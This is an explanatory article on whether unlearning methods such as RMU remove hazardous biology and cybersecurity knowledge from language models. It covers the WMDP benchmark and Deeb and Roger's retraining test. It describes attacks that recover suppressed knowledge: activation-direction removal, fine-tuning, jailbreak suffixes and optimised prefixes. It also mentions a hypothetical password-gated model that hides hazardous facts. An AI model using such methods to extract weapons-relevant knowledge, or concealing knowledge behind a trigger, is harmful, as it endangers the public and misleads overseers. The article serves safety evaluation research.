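# Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger's test of machine unlearning, and the debate over whether unlearning removes knowledge

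## What unlearning is meant to do, and how RMU does it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from the start. The idea grew out of privacy law. A person may have the right to have a company delete their records, but a model trained on those records may still carry traces of them. According to Lizzo and Heck's survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), early researchers therefore aimed for a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the deleted examples. Retraining without those examples guarantees this, but it is usually far too expensive for a large language model, which learns to predict text from a vast amount of it. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper changes with the same effect.

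Safety researchers took up the idea for a different reason. A language model trained on the scientific literature may have learned things that would help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and they would like to remove that knowledge while leaving the rest. Researchers disagree about whether present methods do remove it. In October 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a test suggesting that the methods they tried mostly hide the knowledge rather than remove it. One of those methods was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), whose developers also built the standard test of hazardous knowledge. Much of the later argument concerns what RMU does inside a model.

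### Removing knowledge and hiding it

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer before. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them through a shorter round of training on a smaller body of text. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce while the model processes a prompt, and they change with every token (a word or piece of a word).

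A person with black-box access to a model can send inputs and see outputs, as a chatbot customer does. White-box access also lets them read or change the model's weights and activations. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights.

Developers usually guard against misuse with refusal training, which fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. But the model still has the knowledge, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get it to answer anyway. Developers could also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model may put the information back. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed unlearning as the better option for companies that keep their models on their own servers. If the knowledge is gone, a jailbreak can't retrieve it. A company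 that lets customers fine-tune its models can run the unlearning after the fine-tuning, just before it deploys the model.

An unlearning method typically uses two sets of text. The forget set contains the content that the model should lose, and the retain set represents everything it should keep. Developers then check that the model does badly on questions about the forget set's content and roughly as well as before on everything else.

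That check can't distinguish removal, where the information is no longer in the weights, from hiding, where it is still there but the model fails to show it, because the model gives a wrong answer in both cases. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the ideal as mutual information between the unlearned weights and the forget set that approaches zero, so that even complete knowledge of the weights would reveal nothing about what the forget set contained. Researchers can't measure that quantity directly in a model with billions of weights, so they try to get the knowledge out instead. The jailbreak argument for unlearning depends on removal, because if a method only hides the facts, an attacker just has to find a way past whatever hides them, much as with refusal training.

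### The WMDP questions

Li and colleagues created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) as a public test of hazardous knowledge that would not serve as a manual for attackers. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and the paper's first authors came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the University of California, Berkeley. The test cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%.

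The questions test knowledge that comes before the most dangerous information, is closely related to it or is one component of it, rather than asking for that information directly. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that specialists flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private set. A model they tested scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that scores on the public questions reflect the knowledge people worry about.

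Li and colleagues argue that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan, but that a low score means the model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help. This seems reasonable for a model nobody has tampered with. But if someone has fine-tuned a model specifically to score badly on such topics, the argument assumes that the fine-tuning removed the knowledge rather than hid it, which is the question in dispute.

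### How RMU changes a model

RMU is a form of fine-tuning. Ordinary language-model training scores how well the model predicts the next token, but RMU's training objective scores only the activations at one chosen layer, ℓ, fairly early in the model. Li and colleagues used layer 7 for two of their models and layer 15 for the third. The developers keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and update the weights of a second copy.

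Before training starts, they draw a random vector **u** of length one, with as many entries as the layer has activations, and keep it fixed from then on. The forget loss measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a scaled-up version of this vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot \mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

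Here *x* is a passage from the forget set, L_x is its length in tokens, M_updated(t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ for token *t*, and *c* is a number that sets how large the target is. Training to reduce this loss moves activations on hazardous text towards *c*·**u**, a large vector with no meaning. Later layers receive it instead of the representation they were trained to process, and can extract little from it.

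The retain loss does the opposite job on harmless text. It penalises any departure from the activations of the frozen original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The full objective is a weighted sum, in which α sets how much the preservation of ordinary behaviour counts:

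$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

For Zephyr-7B, the smallest model in the main experiments, the developers set *c* to 6.5 and α to 1200. They found that updating only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ was enough, so the method needs little computation. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated between updates on the two subjects.

The biology forget set consists of the research papers from which the team had drawn WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The training never uses the questions themselves. For the retain set, the team first gathered harmless texts from the same two fields, but they found that RMU worked better with very different text and switched to Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Text close to the forget set could reteach the model the knowledge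 it was meant to lose. They left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

The WMDP question set and its unlearning method were both revised after their first release. The first question set had 4,157 questions, and the revised one has 3,668 (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry). The original method, called CUT, steered activations on hazardous text in a "novice-like" direction. The developers then found that the method's effect came from the size of the activations and that the direction did not matter, so they switched to a random vector and renamed the method RMU. Later researchers mostly mean the revised version. RMU has become a common starting point for other methods. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), for instance, builds on RMU and treats WMDP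 as the standard test for hazardous knowledge.

RMU's objective does not measure whether a fact is still in the weights. A model could reach a low loss by detecting that a passage concerns, say, virology and adding a large vector to its activations, while the knowledge of virology stays intact in the layers above and below. The formulas allow this but do not prove that RMU works this way.

### What the developers found

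RMU lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions, as its developers intended. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning. The last column covers MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used here to measure general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
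| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU removed more than four-fifths of Zephyr-7B's lead over random guessing (25%) on biology questions, while lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by one point. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on the same model. SCRUB, the best of them in biology, only reduced the biology score to 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

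The average loss on MMLU was small, but the loss in neighbouring subjects was larger. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%, while college biology lost only about five points. Li and colleagues considered this a fault because the lost material was introductory. They attributed it to the retain set, Wikitext, which does not show exactly where the hazardous part of a subject ends.

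The developers also checked whether the knowledge was still in the model. One check used linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. The developers trained probes at every layer on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the developers took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information.

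That inference is weaker than it sounds, because probes read the model's activations on hazardous questions, and RMU's training scrambles these from layer ℓ onwards. Before that layer, even the original model may not have computed the answer yet. The probes therefore show only that the answer does not appear in the activations. The weights of the later layers could still store the facts but never receive an input that would retrieve them.

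The second check was an attack with GCG, a program that searches for a nonsense string to add to a prompt so that a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The attack worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned version still gave only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. This comparison rests on two prompts, one from each subject, and GCG can only change the wording of a prompt. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, later recovered much of the lost accuracy by other means.

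Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, where the provider keeps the weights and nobody outside can fine-tune the model after unlearning. They remarked that RMU, because it changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also unlearned Mistral-7B, the base model behind Zephyr, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set and found that its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. (This experiment dates from the first release, so strictly it concerns CUT.) They concluded that the method does not reduce the risk from open-weight models.

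However, that experiment is weak evidence on whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. The fine-tuning text covered the same topics as the questions, so the model could have learned the answers from that text.

### Noise over the knowledge

In the summer of 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai looked more directly at what RMU does. Their informal note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reports a few days' work on the published Zephyr-7B models, with and without RMU. They ran both models on hazardous prompts and compared the activations at the last token. The activations diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, which receives the output of layer 7, RMU's target. The RMU model's activations also became much larger there. On hazardous topics, the RMU model was adding a large, meaningless vector to its internal state, and it produced gibberish.

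If RMU only added a vector to the model's activations, removing that vector should restore the knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the vector's direction by averaging the difference between the original and RMU models' activations, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. They then removed both directions from the RMU model's activations as it ran. This requires white-box access, and their version also used the original model, but it involves no further training, so it taught the model no new facts. The model became coherent again. On WMDP, it regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost in biology and about 45% of what it had lost in cybersecurity. Based on the developers' figures for Zephyr-7B, that would put biology accuracy at roughly 54%, compared with 63.7% for the original model and 31.2% for the unlearned one.

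So at least in biology, most of the drop in performance came from RMU hiding knowledge rather than removing it. The rest is harder to interpret. The repaired model sometimes gave fluent answers that contradicted the original model's, and Arditi and Chughtai called this remaining gap "deep" unlearning. They guessed that RMU had repurposed some neurons that used to contribute to answers on these topics to produce the noise instead, so their old contribution was lost. Preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive.

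One of the WMDP developers welcomed the note in a comment, repeated that the paper had mostly considered attackers without access to the final weights, and wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a more robust kind of refusal. The part of the score that did not recover could mean that some facts were gone from the weights, but it could equally mean that they were still there and that subtracting one or two directions was not enough to recover them.

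## Deeb and Roger's test: retraining on some facts to recover others

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model could have learned the answers anew during fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to lose, then ask it about others that can't be guessed from the first set. If the model answers correctly, the knowledge was still in its weights after unlearning.

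Deeb was at Harvard and in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Roger did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, though the paper lists him under the AI company Anthropic.

### A definition of removal

The World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. Suppose there is another world where it was founded in 1949 and every document about the WHO gives that year. A developer in each world trains a model and then uses unlearning to try to remove the founding year. If the unlearning has removed the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model came from. The weights may still differ because training involves chance, but the differences do not depend on the founding year.

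Deeb and Roger write Y for the answer to the question, θ for the weights after ordinary training and U for the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

This is a demanding standard. If a method made the model always give the wrong one of the two years, the model would score zero on the question. But its weights would still depend on the right answer, and anyone who knew what the method did could reverse it.

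The definition only works for facts that are practically impossible to guess, because unlearning a fact can't stop a model from inferring it from the other information it retains. For example, anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago.

### From the definition to an attack

To estimate how much information is left, Deeb and Roger set up a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer chooses a set of facts that the model knows and splits them at random into two parts, T and V. The developer unlearns both parts. The attacker then receives the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V. The developer's ideal method, U*, is the one that leaves the attacker with the least:

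$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\,\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{acc}_V\big(A(U(\theta),\,T)\big)\big]$$

Here *A* is an attack that starts from the unlearned weights and the facts in T. The expression in square brackets is the accuracy on V after the developer unlearns T and V together and the attacker uses T to attack the result. The 𝔼 averages this accuracy over random splits of the facts. The attacker picks the attack that maximizes the average, and the developer picks the unlearning method that minimizes that maximum.

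Nobody can try every attack, so any one attack gives only a lower bound on what the weights contain. If an attack recovers V, the unlearning method had only hidden those facts, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

The attack that Deeb and Roger study is Retraining on T, or RTT:

1. The developer unlearns all the facts, in T and V alike.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
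3. The tester measures the model's accuracy on V.

Training on T can help recover the facts in V because the developer applied the same method to both. If the method gave the model a general tendency to withhold answers or produce noise, as Arditi and Chughtai's note suggests RMU does, undoing that tendency for T should partly undo it for V. The attacker doesn't need to know what the tendency is or where it is in the model.

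The test is informative because the facts are independent. Earlier researchers had also fine-tuned unlearned models and measured how quickly the lost knowledge returned, but they drew the training examples from the same material as the questions. They could either use very few examples, which made the attack weak, or use more and risk giving away the answers. They also had no way to say how many training steps would count as relearning rather than uncovering hidden knowledge. With independent facts, an attacker can train on hundreds of examples, several times over, without teaching the model anything in V. This partly answers the later objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that fine-tuning tests can re-teach the model.

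### The facts, the methods and the model

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text, and the researchers taught it the fourth.

| Set | Content | How the model learned it | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages |
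| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten categories with little overlap | Pretraining | Five of the ten categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions from WMDP on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | FineWeb-Edu |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning | Some of the MMLU categories |

Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP heavily because many of its questions rely on the same piece of information. Two, for example, ask about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Other questions test a skill, such as working out which inputs make a piece of code return a given value. Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions by searching for keywords. They then discarded near-duplicates using software that scores how similar two texts are, and checked by hand that the closest remaining pairs did not concern the same facts. Their filter was deliberately aggressive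 and cut 3,260 questions to 785, and most of the questions it removed were fine.

The MMLU set separates T and V most strictly, because they come from different categories. Learning how to build a wattmeter doesn't teach a model about political leadership, so training on T seems unlikely to re-teach V.

Deeb and Roger divided each set into five parts of 157 facts, using four parts (628 facts) as T and the fifth as V. They unlearned the facts using plain statements that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the questions, but used four-choice questions for RTT and for measuring accuracy. A method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

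They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found similar results on other models. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Training normally lowers a loss, which is a measure of prediction error, but gradient difference raises it on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set:

$$\text{Loss}_{\text{GD}} = -\text{Loss}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}$$

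The remaining method, random incorrect answer, trains the model on false statements. For example, one question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The correct answer is 1975, and the wrong options are 1971, 1973 and 1978. The method fine-tunes the model on a separate sentence for each wrong year.

All three methods can run at different strengths, depending on the weight of the retain loss. Strong enough unlearning will wreck the model, which makes the loss of a few facts uninteresting. The main results therefore use settings that lower the model's retain accuracy by at most 5% of its original value, so a model that began at 60% could fall no lower than 57%.

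### Most of the knowledge came back

RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy on the forget set, while random incorrect answers had a smaller effect. RTT then brought accuracy close to its original level on all three sets of pretraining knowledge. Deeb and Roger summarise this with the recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

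The original model also goes through RTT because practice on multiple-choice questions might raise any model's score. The recovery rate on pretraining knowledge was at least 88% for all three methods.

That figure is easy to misread, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. In an invented example, the original model scores 70% on V after RTT, and the unlearned model scores 30% before RTT and 65% after. The recovery rate is 65/70, or 93%. If the method had removed every fact in V, the unlearned model would still score about 25% after RTT, for a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. The scale in this example therefore runs from about 36% to 100%, and a recovery rate of 88% would mean that after RTT the unlearned model had roughly 81% of the original model's lead over guessing.

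Stronger unlearning did not change the result much. In a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger reported that no method came close to halving accuracy on V after retraining, even at strengths that had begun to destroy the model. He originally said this of all four sets, but it now holds only for the three from pretraining. This is a looser claim than the 88%, because on a four-choice test a halved score can be close to guessing.

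In case they had set up RMU badly on Llama, Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published. RTT recovered most of the lost accuracy there too.

One choice in the procedure favours the attacker. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights), measured accuracy on V after each of six passes through T, and reported the best of the 36 scores. A real attacker would not have the answers to V and could not choose this way. Picking the best score also inflates the result somewhat, because each score is noisy. They ran RTT on two random choices of V and put the uncertainty at no more than about 5.5 percentage points. Choosing the best score might add a few points, but it can't explain a recovery from near chance to near the original level.

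### The Random Birthdays correction

Deeb and Roger included the birthdays because they could be sure the facts were independent. To check, they ran RTT on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. The highest accuracy they got on V was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Picking the best of many runs could account for much of the difference. They couldn't run the same check on the other sets because Llama had already learned those facts.

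In the first version of the paper, RTT recovered the birthdays as well, and the result looked the same for all four sets. Then a reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found that they had accidentally included a few names more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with new, unique pairs and reran the experiments.

With the clean data, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for random incorrect answers but stayed high for RMU. A rate under 35% is about what a model that had never seen the birthdays would get, assuming the original model knew nearly all of them, as expected after fine-tuning on them. Roger concluded that the first two methods seemed to have removed the information.

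This weakens the claim that current methods never remove anything, but it makes the test more credible. RTT can produce a low score, so the high scores on the other sets are not just an automatic result of fine-tuning. All three methods ran on the same birthdays, so the high recovery rate for RMU must be at least partly due to how RMU works.

The correction also matters for other tests of unlearning. Researchers often fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to make it unlearn them, as in the TOFU test. This is convenient because they know exactly what the model learned and when. But if such facts are easier to remove than facts from pretraining, a method could do well on the invented facts and fail on real hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger now give this warning in their abstract. The evidence for it comes from one set of facts, as Roger acknowledged, though the result was consistent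 across several runs.

It is unclear why the birthdays were easier to remove. Unlike the facts in the other sets, they are random and the model learned them by fine-tuning. Roger thinks the fine-tuning matters more. In the discussion under the post, he pointed to earlier experiments in which the effects of fine-tuning were easy to reverse, and noted that language models can memorise quite random material, such as phone numbers, even if it appears only a few times in the pretraining data. This suggests that randomness alone doesn't make a fact easy to remove.

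A commenter proposed the other explanation. Random birthdays are unrelated to each other, so the model has to memorise each one separately, which may make each easier to delete. It would also mean that training on T could not bring back V, so the low recovery rate might partly reflect a weakness of RTT.

Roger found this plausible but thought it fitted the other results poorly. The exact year of an event also seems quite isolated from other facts. If isolation were the cause, recovery should be lowest for the birthdays, then rise from Years to WMDP to MMLU as the facts become more connected. Instead, recovery was about the same for those three sets and differed only for the birthdays. This is decent evidence against the commenter's explanation, though four sets of facts are not many. Another reader suggested scattering the random birthdays through the pretraining text and then unlearning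 them. Roger knew of no study that made this comparison directly, and pointed to work suggesting that it is surprisingly hard to plant synthetic facts in pretraining.

### A harder case for RTT

RTT works by undoing a general tendency to hide facts. A model could in principle hide facts more selectively, withholding particular people's birthdays while giving everyone else's. Training on T might then reveal the birthdays in T and leave those in V hidden.

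To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were present but hidden. They froze the second half of the layers and fine-tuned the first half on the birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second. The layers that had learned the birthdays could no longer change, so changes to the second half could only hide the birthdays. For the retain set, they used other random birthdays, which pushed the model to distinguish between individual people.

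Unlearning lowered forget accuracy to 35%, and RTT raised it back to 83%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 32% and 92%.) The unlearning took many attempts to get working, but RTT did not.

So RTT can recover facts hidden one person at a time, at least in this artificial case. This makes it more likely that the low recovery rates on the ordinary birthdays reflect real removal, since RTT recovered the same kind of fact when the researchers had only hidden it. But 83% is some way short of 98%, so RTT missed some of the knowledge the researchers had hidden in the weights, and it may miss more in other cases. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result applies to more natural cases of hiding.

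### What RTT can't test

A low recovery rate does not prove removal. Deeb and Roger expect that RTT could fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others. Methods that make a model hard to fine-tune are another concern, though RTT did recover knowledge from a model protected by one of them, RepNoise, after a wider search over learning rates. In the discussion under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger described a more worrying possibility, a model that gives hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, RTT would fail to recover the facts even though the model still held them. The test therefore depends on the assumption that no model can resist a well-equipped attacker with full access to the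 weights, and Roger doubts that any model can.

RTT also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't test most skills directly. It is hard to split the ability to write code into a T and a V such that practising one doesn't help with the other. Roger suggests that RTT could still test many skills through the facts they depend on, since writing Python requires knowing Python's syntax. That seems right for some skills, but an attacker may care more about general competence in a laboratory or in finding software flaws, and it is not obvious which facts to test for those.

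Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only making knowledge hard enough to reach, rather than removing it. They prefer the stricter target because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and testers tend to overestimate it. A commenter on Roger's post also questioned that target, arguing that cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model might leave a hole of such a distinctive shape that a little fine-tuning would bring the rest back. Roger replied that an attacker might exploit such a hole too. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the facts have not been removed if the shape of the hole still carries information about them. The objection is stronger for a connected story like Harry Potter than for a list of unrelated dates, where knowing some entries shouldn't help to fill in the others.

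Deeb and Roger end by recommending that developers of unlearning methods state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach. If the aim is removal, they recommend testing the method against attacks that try to recover the knowledge, such as RTT. They also recommend publishing the code and the unlearned models so that others can check the results. Deeb and Roger could do this for RMU because Li and colleagues had released theirs.

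## How Lynch, Łucki and others tested unlearning, and whether such tests re-teach the model

RTT is one of several tests for knowledge that unlearning has hidden. The tests differ in how much access the tester has to the model, and in how strongly a return to correct answers shows that the knowledge was still there.

| What the tester does | Access | What it means if the answers come back |
|---|---|---|
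| Rewords the questions, translates them or uses a jailbreak | Black-box | The knowledge was in the weights, unless the prompt gave it away |
| Trains a probe to read answers from the activations | White-box | The model still works out the answer internally |
| Removes part of the activations or deletes some weights | White-box | The weights still held the knowledge, since the tester taught the model nothing |
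| Fine-tunes on text about the unlearned subject | White-box | The model kept the knowledge or learned it again from the text |
| Fine-tunes on unrelated text or independent facts | White-box | The weights still held the knowledge, if the text really gives no help |

As with RTT, a failed attack proves little in any of these cases.

### A model that had unlearned Harry Potter

In February 2024, Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested a model called "Who's Harry Potter" in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its developers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, had fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic content replaced anything specific to Harry Potter. On Familiarity, a score for which GPT-4 judges how well a model continues passages about Harry Potter, the unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

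Lynch and colleagues suspected that this score overstated how well the method worked, because a model needs to produce Harry Potter terms to score well and the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid them. They also gave the original and unlearned models trivia questions. The unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer questions and only a little worse on questions with two options. Probes could extract the right answer from either model's activations equally well, at least for easy questions. The trivia result is the most telling because the test involved no training or hints.

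They also raised the Familiarity score modestly with jailbreaks, and by adding the first lines of the first book or a short summary to the prompt. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, brought the score close to the original model's. The fine-tuning result is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since the model could have learned the names and terms from those sentences.

The unlearning had some effect. The unlearned model still scored below the original when the prompts were in Spanish or Russian, and unlearning lowered the score more than telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter did. But the unlearned model also lost Familiarity with related subjects, such as English mythology.

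### Unlearning compared with refusal training

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (September 2024), Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning gives more protection than ordinary safety training. They counted unlearning as a failure if anyone could recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by fine-tuning on data with little or no information about the unlearned knowledge. Their standard is close to Deeb and Roger's, but it doesn't require the facts to be independent of each other.

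They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published. They trained the second with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from chosen answers, in this case the correct answers to hazardous questions. They trained the third, for comparison, to prefer refusals to answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of safety training. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

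| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Each of these tests restored more of the lost accuracy after RMU than after plain refusal training. Removing directions from the activations restored all the accuracy lost through RMU. Arditi and Chughtai had recovered less with the same idea, but they used a single direction for all layers.

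Later authors most often cite the result of fine-tuning on ten samples. Łucki and colleagues call these samples unrelated, but they do come from the same broad field, general biology. The retain set excludes only the hazardous topics. Still, the RMU model regained about 32 percentage points, or some 400 of the 1,273 questions, and it is hard to see how it could learn 400 specialist answers from ten passages of general biology. All three models recovered fully with 1,000 samples, but this is weaker evidence against re-teaching because a thousand passages can contain many relevant facts.

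NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues wrote that it "shows signs of deep unlearning". They suggested that similar methods, which push a model away from the hazardous text, might be promising for removing knowledge from the weights. But NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by one point, so some of the accuracy that did not come back may reflect general damage to the model rather than removal of the knowledge. The full recovery after 1,000 samples also suggests that the knowledge remained, unless those samples taught it.

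Łucki and colleagues also tried to read answers from the model's intermediate layers. On RMU this gave at best 31.8% accuracy, barely more than asking the model the questions, although other attacks on the same model recovered nearly all the knowledge. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that knowledge has been removed, a possibility that Li and colleagues' own probing results had left open. Łucki and colleagues describe Deeb and Roger's result as concurrent work that supports theirs. In their summary, fine-tuning on data from the unlearned subject undoes RMU and two other methods, even when that data isn't directly related to the knowledge that returns.

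### The objection that tests supply the answers

In June 2025, Feng, Xu and colleagues, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, disputed this kind of evidence in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that an attack can put information into a model, which a tester then mistakes for knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

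Their main experiment uses TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, which they turned into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author. They chose Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it had no hidden knowledge of these people to recover. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on held-out questions still rose significantly.

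This shows that accuracy can rise after fine-tuning without any hidden knowledge, but the rise has several possible causes. Feng and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations in the data and say that each question concerns a different person. But with ten questions per author, that holds only if they kept each author's questions together when they split the data, which they do not say they did. If they drew 500 questions at random, about 94% of the authors would appear in the training data, and learning one fact about an author, such as a birthplace, can help the model guess another. The model may also have got better at multiple-choice questions in general, or learned that right answers tend to look a certain way.

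Their other argument concerns the optimised prefix, a string of 100 tokens that a program tunes until the model answers correctly. The model has a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, so such a string can hold about

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Naming one of four options takes two bits, so supplying 55% of the answers to about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that the prefix may already contain enough information to produce the right answers. Their figure is a little higher than what a prefix would need, because guessing gets a quarter of the remaining questions right.

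Although a string could hold the answers, it is much more likely that the prefix stopped the model from recognising the topic as hazardous, as Łucki and colleagues designed it to do. They tuned the prefix on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and then tested it on the whole set. The tuning also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, which could in principle have leaked information about other answers, but nothing in the procedure selected for prefixes that carried it. The unlearned model would also have had to decode hundreds of answers from near-gibberish, which nobody had trained it to do.

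Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, tuned a prefix on that model with seven questions, and gave the prefix to the original Llama. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. But the prefix could equally have helped a weak model use knowledge it already had, since nobody had unlearned anything from it and its developers hadn't excluded biology from its training. To distinguish between these explanations, they would need to repeat the test on questions whose answers the model could not know.

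The experiment does point to a missing comparison, because Łucki and colleagues do not report the original model's score with the prefix. If a prefix also helps a model that has unlearned nothing, then some of the rise in an unlearned model's score is not recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger make this kind of comparison by putting the original model through RTT too and dividing the unlearned model's score by the original's.

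### Letters and sentences

Testers can score a multiple-choice question by which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability of coming next, or by which answer it gives the highest probability when written out in full. Feng and colleagues found that the scoring method greatly affects the results. With the optimised prefix, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 53.9% by letter but 26.3%, close to chance, when they judged the model's own written answers. Fine-tuning attacks also restored accuracy by letter, but restored much less of it by full answer text, especially for NPO.

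They also measured the shortest prompt that could draw out the right answer. When the model had to write the answer itself, RMU made the right answer harder to draw out than in the original model, and NPO made it easier. When the model only had to choose among the four letters, the two methods gave similar results, so a developer's choice between them could depend on the format.

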